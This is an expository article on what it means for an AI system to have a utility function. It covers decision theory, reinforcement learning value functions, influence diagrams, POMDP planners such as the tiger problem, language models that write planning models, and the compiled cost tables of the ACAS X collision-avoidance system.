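# Explicit and implicit utility in AI systems, from expected-utility planners to language models

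## What does it mean to have a utility function?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, ranking them from worse to better. When the result of an action is uncertain, the numbers also determine how much risk is worth taking for a better outcome. Economists and philosophers developed the idea to describe human choice, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it both to design machines that make choices and to describe the choices of existing machines. Some planning programs store a utility function and calculate with it before every action. Some game-playing systems learn to estimate how good a position is and use those estimates in their search. Developers train language models on a numerical objective, and researchers later infer the models' preferences from their answers. People use the term "utility function" in all of these cases, but not always with the same meaning.

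### Outcomes, lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in as much detail as matters to the agent choosing. A lottery is a set of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone wondering whether to live on a boat for a year. If the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, moving aboard is a lottery with a 50% chance of a year afloat without storm damage and a 50% chance of a year afloat with it. Staying in her home town is a lottery with a single outcome, life as usual. A preference is a ranking of two options. On one common definition, an agent prefers x to y if she is disposed to choose x when she could have either. On another, she prefers x to y if she judges x more choiceworthy.

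The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all the states the world might be in, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome that the action has in that state:

EU(A) = p(S1) · u(O1) + p(S2) · u(O2) + … + p(Sm) · u(Om)

Thoma gives the undamaged year a utility of 200, the damaged year 20 and life at home 100. Sailing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying home, so she should sail.

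It is fair to ask where numbers like 200 and 20 come from. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that preferences alone can supply them, provided the preferences range over lotteries and obey four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
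- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, she still does after someone mixes each of them with the same chance of a third lottery C.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The continuity axiom also gives a way to measure u. We assign utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, then vary the odds of a gamble between them until the agent is indifferent between the gamble and some middling outcome. The middling outcome's utility is the gamble's probability of yielding the best outcome. For the would-be sailor, this probability is 4/9, because 4/9 × 200 + 5/9 × 20 = 100. She goes because her boat's actual chance of being seaworthy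 is slightly higher than 4/9.

The sailor's utilities are 200, 100 and 20 on one scale and 1, 4/9 and 0 on the other, and both scales describe her preferences equally well. In general, u is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each changes no preferences. "Twice as good" therefore has no meaning, since 200 is twice 100 but 1 is not twice 4/9. Ratios of differences, however, stay the same. The step from home to the undamaged boat is 1.25 times the step from the damaged boat to home on either scale.

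### Two programs with the same choices

The theorem applies to any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms, regardless of how she arrives at her choices.

Suppose a delivery firm has a program that picks a route for its van each morning. The motorway gets the van in early unless a jam makes it late, and the back road always gets it in on time. The program receives one of three forecasts, a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of a jam. One version of the program stores a utility of 10 for early, 6 for on time and 0 for late. It multiplies these by their probabilities, which gives the motorway an expected utility of 9, 7 or 5, depending on the forecast. The back road's is always 6, so the program takes the motorway at 10% and 30% and the back road at 50%. Another version makes the same choices without storing utilities or multiplying anything, by looking up the forecast in a list that gives the motorway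 for 10% and 30% and the back road for 50%.

Someone watching the van cannot tell which program is running. Both programs have an *as-if utility*, a utility function that fits the system's choices however it makes them. The *procedural reading* is the stronger claim that a system chooses by computing and comparing expected utilities, which is true only of the calculating program. Thoma traces a similar distinction to Herbert Simon, who separated substantive from procedural rationality. An action may have the highest expected utility even if the agent never worked that out, and agents who calculate badly may do better with a simple rule.

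The calculating program is easier to update when the firm's preferences change. If the firm decides that arriving on time is worth 8, an engineer edits one number and the program switches to the back road at 30%. The list program has no such number, so the engineer has to work out which lines are now wrong. She also couldn't have recovered the original 6 from the van's behavior, because with early at 10 and late at 0, any figure between 5 and 7 produces the same three routes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result assumes preferences over all lotteries, but three mornings of driving reveal only three choices.

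Philosophers of economics have argued over the same gap in people. Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016) contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. He prefers the mentalistic interpretation for describing agents but holds that normative uses of the theory need the behaviouristic one. Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016) defends mentalism. It uses an example from Amartya Sen in which a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one, though at home he would take the larger. He may have elaborate preferences about apples in company, or he may be following a norm of politeness. Both accounts fit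 his choices but attribute different processes to him. Asking him or watching him in new situations could distinguish them. Dietrich and List describe this difference with two terms from the decision theorist Peter Wakker. A paramorphic model gets the choices right but not the process behind them, while a homeomorphic model gets both right. The expected-utility calculation is a paramorphic model of the list program and a homeomorphic model of the calculating one.

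Their main argument is that scientists should provisionally accept as real whatever their best theories are committed to, unless they have independent reason to doubt the theory, and that the best theories of economic choice are committed to preferences and beliefs. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues instead that even those who want everyday psychological explanations should read preferences behaviourally. In the van's case, at least, there is an independent reason for doubt, since anyone who opens the list program can see that the calculation is missing. Software is easier to inspect than a person, but a large neural network is very hard to interpret even when its internals are open to inspection.

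### Reward, policy and value

The van makes one choice a day, independent of the others. Many AI systems act many times in a row. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, describes this as follows. In state s, the system takes an action a and receives a number called the reward, R(s, a). The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value function Vπ(s) is the expected total of discounted future reward from state s if the system follows π.

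The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of a state to the values of the states that may come next. For a policy that picks one action in each state it is

Vπ(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) Vπ(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the value of being here is the reward for this step plus the discounted average value of wherever the step leads. For the best possible policy the same relation holds with a choice in it:

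V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Suppose a robot is three steps from a charger, the step that reaches it earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value is 1 one step away, 0.9 two steps away, and 0.81 at the start. If the robot can instead use a weak socket beside the starting point, which gives an immediate reward of 0.7 and ends the run, it does better to walk to the charger, since 0.81 exceeds 0.7. With γ = 0.8, the walk is worth only 0.64, so the socket is the better choice. The discount factor is therefore as much a part of the objective as the rewards are.

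In terms of utility, the outcome is the whole history of states and actions, and its utility is the total discounted reward. The value function differs from this utility function because it gives the expected utility of continuing from a given state under a particular policy, so it changes when the policy does. If the robot's policy is to stand still, every state has value 0, although the charger is worth as much as before. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that step-by-step rewards also miss preferences about how things unfold over time. For example, they cannot express a wish to visit every room once before returning, unless the state records which rooms the robot has visited.

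### Four senses of having a utility function

Claims about an AI system's utility may concern its choices, its training, its internal workings or its controls, and each calls for different evidence.

An as-if utility needs only a record of choices. If some utility function reproduces them, the system has one in this sense.

A *training objective* is the reward or loss (a score for how wrong an output is) that developers use to adjust a system during training. It can be read from the training code, but it need not be present when the system runs. Suppose the firm had produced its three-line list by trial and error, scoring each trip 10, 6 or 0 and keeping the route with the best average score for each forecast. The list program would then have had a training objective, but it would still contain no utilities.

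A *represented evaluation* is an internal quantity that tracks how good the options are and causally affects the choice. In the calculating program, the 9, 7 and 5 are such quantities, and they can be found in the code. In a neural network they aren't labelled, so researchers have to find a quantity that rises and falls with the quality of the options, change it without changing the inputs, and check that the choice changes as predicted. Correlation alone is weak evidence, because a network may compute a number that no later computation uses.

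In the strictest sense, a system has a utility function if it has a *replaceable objective*, a separate input that can be changed on its own to change the system's choices accordingly. To test for this, we can swap the objective, leave everything else the same, and see whether the system serves the new objective across many situations. The calculating program passed this test when its 6 was changed to an 8. Editing a line of the list also changes a choice, but only that one, and the engineer has to work out the new objective's consequences for each forecast herself. Some systems have a represented evaluation without a replaceable objective. For example, a third van program might store finished totals for every route and forecast and pick the route with the larger total. It would really be comparing options, but if the penalty for lateness rose, someone would have to recompute every motorway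 total.

An *explicit utility* is a utility that a system contains as an identifiable component and uses to compare options while it runs. An *implicit utility* is one that observers can only infer from the system's behavior or training.

### Why any behavior fits some utility function

Without further conditions, establishing an as-if utility takes no evidence, because one can be constructed for any policy. If the policy chooses one action in each situation, we can assign utility 1 to every possible history in which the system always follows it and 0 to all others. Following the policy then guarantees a utility of 1, whatever the environment does, and no expected utility can be higher. Any departure that has some chance of occurring lowers the expected utility, so the policy is optimal. By this construction, even a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximizes expected utility. If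 the policy randomizes, we can assign utility 1 to every history made up of actions to which it gives nonzero probability, and 0 to the rest. The policy is again optimal, although other policies now do equally well.

A reward function can also be constructed to make any deterministic policy optimal. It assigns a reward of 1 to the action the policy picks in each state and 0 to any other action. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, following the policy is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Departing from it on the first step and then returning to it is worth only 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

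In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the research group AI Impacts credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with observing that any history of behavior is consistent with some utility function, which critics have used against certain arguments for AI risk. This is compatible with the axioms ruling out some preferences, because whether someone's preferences violate the axioms depends on how outcomes are described. In the standard example, which AI Impacts uses, someone prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. She will pay a little to swap her apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and again to swap the pear for an apple, so she ends up with the fruit she started with and less money. Her preferences violate transitivity, but only if the apple at the end is the same outcome as the apple at the start.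 Thoma shows that the cycle disappears if the two are described as different outcomes. She adds that with fine enough descriptions no outcome ever occurs twice, so nobody could reveal a cycle by acting on it. This applies to Shah's observation because whole histories are descriptions of this kind.

### Restrictions that give the claim content

One remedy is to let utilities attach only to outcomes and to limit how finely outcomes may be divided. Thoma reviews several proposals. John Broome would treat two outcomes as distinct only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit would do so if they differ in some quality the agent cares about, where caring is not itself a matter of preferences over outcomes. James Dreier would do so if there are circumstances in which the agent actually prefers one to the other. Dreier's rule may divide outcomes more finely than the other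 two, and the finer the division, the less the axioms exclude. All three proposals were designed for people, and it is far from clear what it would be irrational for a machine to prefer. For an AI system, the practical course is to fix the list of outcomes before looking at the choices. The drawback is that an agent can then lack a utility function even though nothing is wrong with its choices, as happens with Sen's dinner guest if the list contains only apples.

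Simplicity is another restriction. The utility function that rewards a policy for being itself is about as long as the policy, and so it compresses nothing, whereas three numbers cover the van at any forecast. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, develop a related idea. An environment with ten states and four actions has just over a million policies that pick one action per state. Every one of them is optimal for some reward, but some are optimal for a great many rewards and others only for contrived ones. Xu and Rivera score a policy π₀ by a ratio:

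G(π₀) = P(π₀ | draw a reward at random, then a near-optimal policy for it) / P(π₀ | draw a policy at random)

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments of this size, computed optimal policies for randomly drawn rewards in half of them, used random policies in the rest, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most informative feature was whether the policy took actions that lead from a state straight back to itself. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed did this less and could reach more states. This suggests that in small environments, optimization can be detected statistically from a policy's behavior. It is uncertain how far this applies to large systems, and Xu and Rivera chose the features by hand.

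A preference for simpler models also cannot distinguish a person who pursues her preferences from one who acts against them, according to a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite. If the van's utilities are all negated and its program picks the route with the *lowest* expected utility, it chooses the same routes, and the description is barely longer. Anyone fitting a utility function therefore has to assume from the outset that the system maximizes it.

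The most useful restriction is probably to require that a utility function fitted to some of the choices predict others. The van's three known routes put its utility for arriving on time between 5 and 7. It should therefore take the motorway at a 20% chance of a jam, where the motorway is worth 8, and the back road at 60%, where the motorway is worth 4. At 40% the motorway is worth 6, which is within the range, so the fit gives no prediction. The claim would fail if the van took the back road at 20%, because no utilities for early, on time and late would fit all four choices. Expected utility changes in a straight line with the probability of a jam, so a van that prefers the motorway at 10% and 30% must also prefer it at 20%. A utility function over histories could accommodate the back road at 20%, but only after someone had seen the van take it.

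Real choices are often noisy, so researchers who infer preferences from them commonly use Boltzmann rationality, a model in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β · EU), where EU is the option's expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that choice is purely random when β is zero and approaches strict maximization as β grows. At the 30% forecast, where the motorway has an expected utility of 7 and the back road 6, the van would take the motorway 73% of the time if β were 1 and 99% of the time if β were 5. One odd route would then weaken the utility function's fit without refuting it, and the test would be whether the function predicts many new choices better than rival models do. Even perfect predictions would not settle whether the van calculates expected utility, since a list with an entry for every whole percentage would predict its choices at those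 forecasts equally well.

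## How does an expected-utility planner choose?

The builders of an expected-utility planner write its calculation themselves, so they don't have to guess whether it calculates, as someone watching the delivery van would. They supply a probabilistic model of the world and a utility for each possible outcome. A general-purpose procedure, the solver, then computes what to do. The calculating van program is a very small planner, with one decision and one uncertain event. Larger planners often have to choose between acting now and gathering more information first. Influence diagrams and partially observable Markov decision processes are two standard ways to state such problems.

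### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem that is precise enough for a computer to solve. Ronald Howard and James Matheson set out the method in a 1981 paper on decision analysis. The diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows:

- A chance node stands for something uncertain, such as a traffic jam, and holds a table of probabilities.
- A decision node stands for a choice and holds a list of options.
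- A utility node holds a table of numbers, one for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that that node's table depends on the node at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node, called an information arc, means that the agent will know the value at the tail when she chooses. In the van's diagram, an information arc runs from the forecast to the choice of route, but none runs from the jam.

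To solve the diagram, we start from the last decision and work backwards, summing over chance nodes and maximizing over decisions. Suppose an agent decides whether to run a test t, sees a result r, and then takes an action d while the state s of the world is still hidden. Her highest achievable expected utility is

max over t of Σr [ max over d of Σs P(s) P(r | s, t) · (U(t) + U(s, d)) ]

The order of the operations follows the information arcs. The agent knows r when she picks d, so she can pick a different d for each r, and the sum over r is outside the inner maximization. She doesn't yet know s, so the sum over s is inside it.

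Analysts used to expand an influence diagram into a decision tree, with a branch for every sequence of choices and events, before solving it. Ross Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) gave an algorithm that finds the optimal policy for any well-formed diagram by working on the diagram directly. The algorithm removes nodes one at a time, averaging over chance nodes and maximizing over decision nodes. If an arrow between two chance nodes prevents a removal, the algorithm first reverses the arrow with Bayes' rule.

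### Whether to test before drilling

A classic example comes from Howard Raiffa's *Decision Analysis*, which Harvard's *Unit IV Case Study* adapts. An oil prospector, or wildcatter, must decide whether to drill at a site before his option on it expires. For $10,000 he can first run a seismic test, which shows no structure underground, an open structure or a closed structure, the most promising result. The table gives his profit from drilling, in thousands of dollars, and the probability of each combination of deposit and test result.

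| Deposit | Profit | No structure | Open structure | Closed structure | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | −70 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Wet | 50 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Soaking | 200 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Suppose first that his utility is his profit in thousands. Drilling without a test has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−70) + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 20, and not drilling has a utility of 0.

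If he tests, he should calculate the value of drilling separately for each result. For "no structure", drilling contributes 0.30 × (−70) + 0.09 × 50 + 0.02 × 200 = −12.5, so he should not drill, which contributes 0. Drilling contributes 11.5 for an open structure and 21 for a closed one. These figures already include the probability of each result, so we can add them to get 32.5, or 22.5 after paying for the test. He should therefore test, and drill unless the test shows no structure. Since the test raises his expected profit from 20 to 32.5 before its cost, he should be willing to pay up to $12,500 for it.

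A program in a GeneNetwork code repository represents this problem as an influence diagram and also arrives at 22.5. It stores the utilities in two separate tables, one for the cost of testing and one for the profit from drilling, so a user can edit them without changing the probabilities. If the wildcatter could recover $10,000 worth of equipment from a dry hole, the utility of drilling a dry hole would rise from −70 to −60. Drilling without testing would then be worth 25 and testing first 24.5, so he should skip the test.

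The wildcatter's utility need not equal his profit, however. In the case study, he has $100,000 in assets and states a few preferences about risk, so we can measure his utilities much as we measured the sailor's. We assign utility 0 to losing everything and utility 1 to gaining $300,000. He is indifferent between his present position and an even gamble on those two outcomes, so his present position has utility 0.5. He values a certain gain of $100,000 the same as an even chance of gaining $300,000 or nothing, so that gain has utility 0.75. He would also pay up to $60,000 to insure against an even chance of losing everything, so a loss of $60,000 has utility 0.25. If we join these points with straight lines, drilling at once has an expected utility of 0.456, testing first has 0.495, and walking away has 0.5. This cautious wildcatter therefore walks away from a site where a profit-maximizing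 one would test, though both use the same probabilities. The difference between walking away and testing is so small that a smooth curve through the same points could reverse the result.

### Planning when the state is hidden

An influence diagram needs new nodes for every step, so it becomes unwieldy for an agent that acts hundreds of times. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) defines the rules for a single step and reuses them at each one. The two formalisms are closely related. In *A POMDP Approach to Influence Diagram Evaluation*, Hansen, Shi and Khaled solve influence diagrams by generalizing a method for POMDPs.

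A POMDP is the reinforcement learning setup with hidden states. It is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), usually with a discount factor γ. S, A and R are the states, actions and rewards as before, and T(s, a, s′) is the transition probability written earlier as P(s′ | s, a). Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′.

Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a *belief* b, which assigns a probability to each state. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

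b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σs T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. The factor O then puts more weight on states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the belief update with an agent in a row of four cells. The agent can recognize the third cell, which is the goal, but the others look alike. Each move goes in the wrong direction 10% of the time, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the other three cells. It tries to move east and does not see the goal. It now assigns a probability of 0.10 to the first cell and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. The first cell is unlikely because the agent can only be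 there if its move went the wrong way.

The belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the current state, so an optimal policy needs no other memory. The planner can therefore treat the belief as the state. Its expected immediate reward for action a is the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by b(s). Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may appear to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the average is the agent's true expected reward because a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities of the states, but this answer fails if the model is incorrect.

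A plan for several steps is a tree, with a first action and then, for each possible observation, a plan for the remaining steps. The value of following plan p from belief b is the average of its values in the individual states. The optimal value for t steps is the best of these averages:

Vt(b) = max over p of Σs b(s) Vp(s)

With two states, we can plot each plan's value as a straight line against the probability of one of them. The optimal value follows the highest line at each probability, forming a convex curve that sags between its ends. A report moves the belief toward one end or the other. Because the curve is convex, the average value of the beliefs the report may lead to is never lower than the value of the present belief, and is often higher. Listening is worthwhile when this gain exceeds the utility lost by listening.

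### Exact, point-based and online solvers

An exact solver keeps every plan that is best for some belief. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Most are not best for any belief, so solvers are designed to avoid generating them. The witness algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues looks for a belief for which some plan beats every plan in its current set, adds the best plan for that belief, and repeats until no such belief remains. Even so, exact planning over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve it in general.

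Point-based solvers improve the value function only at selected beliefs. SARSOP, which Hanna Kurniawati, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee introduced in 2008, concentrates on beliefs that the agent could reach by acting nearly optimally. It also maintains an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value, so users can see how far the current policy might fall short of the optimum.

An online solver plans only from the current belief. The agent takes one action, receives an observation, updates its belief and plans again. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, draws possible states from the belief, simulates what might follow, and runs most of its simulations on the actions that have done best so far. DESPOT, from 2013, draws a limited number of random scenarios and searches for a plan that does well across them. It penalizes large plans, which may do well on the sampled scenarios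 only by luck.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues also introduced what has become the standard small example of a POMDP. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 each time, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. In the version used here, the problem ends when the agent opens a door, and future rewards are not discounted.

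One report raises the probability of the side it names from 50% to 85%. A contrary report returns it to 50%, so the belief depends only on the lead, which is the number of reports for one side minus the number for the other. With a lead of n, the odds that the leading side is right are (0.85/0.15)ⁿ to 1. The best plan is therefore to listen until the lead reaches some number and then open the opposite door. The table gives the value of each such plan from the start, which is the expected result at the door minus the average total penalty for listening.

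| Lead before opening | Chance of the prize | Average number of reports | Value if the tiger costs 100 | Value if the tiger costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 1.00 | −7.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.68 | 3.99 | 6.41 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.24 | 5.16 | 5.60 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.70 | 4.19 | 4.27 |

If opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100, the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger three more times behind one door than behind the other, which gives an expected utility of about 5.2. If the penalty is only 20, a difference of two is enough, and the expected utility rises to about 6.4.

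At a lead of two, the best action depends on the penalty for finding the tiger. If the penalty is 20, opening now is worth 0.970 × 10 − 0.030 × 20 = 9.09. Listening again subtracts 1 and the agent can never win more than 10, so listening is worth at most 9, and the agent should open. If the penalty is 100, opening now is worth only 6.68, while listening until the lead reaches three is worth 7.84, even after allowing for the reports that will go the other way.

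In the original version, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening, the agent keeps playing, and later rewards are discounted. The best plan there is to open a door at a lead of two, even though the penalty for finding the tiger is 100, partly because each additional report delays the next prize. Without discounting, opening at a lead of two would earn about 1.08 per step in the long run, compared with about 0.98 at a lead of three.

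### The reward as a separate input

Between the two tiger plans, a single number in R changed from −100 to −20. The probabilities and the solver stayed the same, and nobody retrained anything. The planner is in effect a function with several arguments:

action = plan(T, O, R, γ, b)

To give the planner a new objective, the user only has to change R, and the planner can then pursue that objective from any starting belief. The solver is just as easy to replace. For example, the R-universe documentation for one POMDP package defines the tiger problem, and the user selects a solution algorithm with a separate argument. Some trained agents can also take a new reward, but they depend on what they learned in training, whereas a planner can use an unfamiliar reward table immediately.

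A user can only swap in a reward table that refers to states the model contains. If we wanted the agent to avoid waking the tiger, we would first have to add whether the tiger is asleep to S and specify how listening affects it. The planner also has to run again after the change. If engineers solve the problem in advance and install only the finished policy, as they have done for aircraft collision avoidance, editing the original table does not change the installed system.

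As with the van, behavior alone narrows the objective only to a range. An observer who sees the agent wait for a lead of three, and who knows every other number in the problem, can infer only that the penalty for opening the tiger's door is between about 53 and 316. She can infer even less if she doesn't know how accurate the agent's hearing is. In the original version of the problem, Kaelbling and colleagues found that reducing this accuracy from 85% to 65% raises the required lead from two to five. An observer who didn't know about the reduction could easily conclude that the penalty was larger.

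### Approximate solvers and wrong models

A system that stores a utility function may still fail to maximize it. Some planning methods come with a bound on the shortfall, but many practical solvers do not. One method with a bound is value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value. Kaelbling and colleagues cite the result that if the last update changed no state's value by more than ε, the resulting policy loses less than 2εγ/(1 − γ) compared with the optimal policy, where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the loss is below 0.38.

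Some solvers also compare options by a quantity other than expected reward. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) use a fast planner that ranks possible sequences of beliefs. A sequence ranks higher if its expected reward is higher, and lower if it relies on unlikely observations or leaves the agent uncertain. Two adjustable weights set how much the unlikely observations and the uncertainty count. Curtis and colleagues say that the planner is not optimal, though it was good enough for the problems they tried. The reward program in such a system is still an explicit utility, but an as-if utility fitted to the system's choices might also reflect the other two terms.

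An exact solver can also do badly if its model is wrong. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem hears correctly only 70% of the time, but the probability in its model is still 85%. With a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door, the planner listens until one side leads by three and computes a value of 5.2. It actually opens the tiger's door 7% of the time and listens 6.4 times on average, so the plan is worth about −4.4. The whole loss comes from the wrong probability in O, since the reward table was right and the maximization was exact.

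### Language models that write the model or the reward

Building these models is laborious. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* that SARSOP, POMCP and DESPOT need complete models specified by hand, and that few systems combine these planners with models written by a language model. POMDP Coder, built by Curtis and colleagues, follows this general approach but uses their own planner. A language model writes four short programs, for the starting states, transitions, observations and rewards. The system checks them against ten human demonstrations and further experience, and sends the language model examples that the programs failed to cover. The planner takes the finished programs and the current belief as inputs.

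In simulated grid worlds and two classical problems, including the tiger problem, POMDP Coder did at least as well as every method it was compared with. One of those methods, which asked a language model directly for each action, often got stuck in loops. A version of POMDP Coder that learned only from the demonstrations walked into lava, because no demonstration had shown that lava is deadly. POMDP Coder needs access to the true states after each attempt, which are easy to get in a simulator but often hard to get elsewhere.

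*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its system, Pinductor, scores a proposed model by how well the model's beliefs account for the observations, and it performs about as well as language-model methods with access to the hidden states. In most of the paper's tasks, however, the score covers only the transitions, observations and starting states. A mistake in the reward program affects the outcome only through the examples of wrong predictions that the language model receives when it revises the code. A model could therefore score well even if its reward program was wrong.

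In *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (2025), a language model generates the reward functions for robot tasks along with the states and actions. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) uses a language model to propose where unseen objects might be and what an ambiguous human request might mean. The planner then searches over a belief that covers both, so uncertainty about the goal becomes part of the hidden state. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) has a language model turn written rules and sample games into a Python program, which a tree search then uses to choose moves. The language model also writes rough value functions to guide the search. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar interface, with one function for the effect of a move and another for the players' payoffs,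 so even a machine-written game model can keep its objective separate from the effects of moves.

It is hard to tell when such a program is accurate enough to plan with. Developers commonly accept it once it predicts every move correctly in a sample of random games. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, tested this practice with a game that had an additional tiebreak rule. The rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A model without the rule could pass the check with a perfect score, and it was at least 98% accurate on the positions that the planner considered. Yet a planner equivalent to one using this model won only 40.4% of its games against a planner with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both had the true rules. The expected damage follows a simple formula:

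danger = cost in play × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

Here rarity is the probability that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the check. A check of 20 games would miss the tiebreak rule 60% of the time, and a check of 100 games would miss it 8% of the time. Aguilar Martín designed the rule to expose the problem, so the experiment does not show how often written models contain such gaps. It does suggest testing the model on the positions that a competent planner seeks out. In a second game he built, a model with a faulty belief function passed a check on 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing just one random game in the check with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

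Language models can also discard the uncertainty that a POMDP would preserve. Huang and colleagues gave them statistics about a set of floor plans, such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time. In one method they tested, a language model fills in the missing facts and passes the completed description to a conventional planner that does not handle probabilities. The language models wrote likely connections into the description almost as if they were certain. When the statistics were reliable, planning on these assumptions took about 40% fewer calls to the language model than planning only on what the agent had observed. A POMDP planner would have kept the 83% in its belief and could have weighed the consequences of being wrong.

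*UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) does not use an external solver. It describes a task as an influence diagram in which the language model's answer is the only decision, and it supplies a written utility function. The model has to estimate the expected value of each part of the function and find the answer with the highest total. A user can replace the function as easily as the wildcatter's profit table. But because no separate program does the maximization, the written function alone is not evidence that the model chose its answer by calculating expected utility.

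## What happens to the utility when a plan is compiled?

Compiling a plan means running the solver in advance and installing only its results. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory took this approach with the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The designers set penalties and solve the decision problem on the ground, and the aircraft carries the resulting table of numbers. Researchers have compressed a table of this kind for drones into small neural networks.

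ACAS X is the intended successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large commercial aircraft must carry. TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules. These rules are hard to revise. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that TCAS Version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. The designers of ACAS X instead specify how aircraft and pilots behave and which events are undesirable, and the solver computes when to alert.

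### The costs

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) gives the costs for an early, simplified model in which two aircraft approach each other head-on.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| Issuing an alert | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory, such as from climb to descend | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory to a faster climb or descent | 0.009 |
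| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

Costs are rewards with the sign reversed, so the best advisory has the lowest expected cost. If we ignore the smaller items, an alert is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the values "somewhat arbitrarily", and later tuning changed them.

A state in this model consists of the aircraft's relative altitude, their two vertical speeds, the time until they pass each other and the current advisory. The grid has 8.7 million such states. The solver uses dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards one second at a time:

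J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over a′ of J(s′, a′)

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a in state s, and J(s, a) is the expected total cost from then on. This is the Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards and no discounting. The computation took less than a minute. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports a computation time of about 10 minutes and a table of about 300 megabytes for a fuller model with up to 10 million states.

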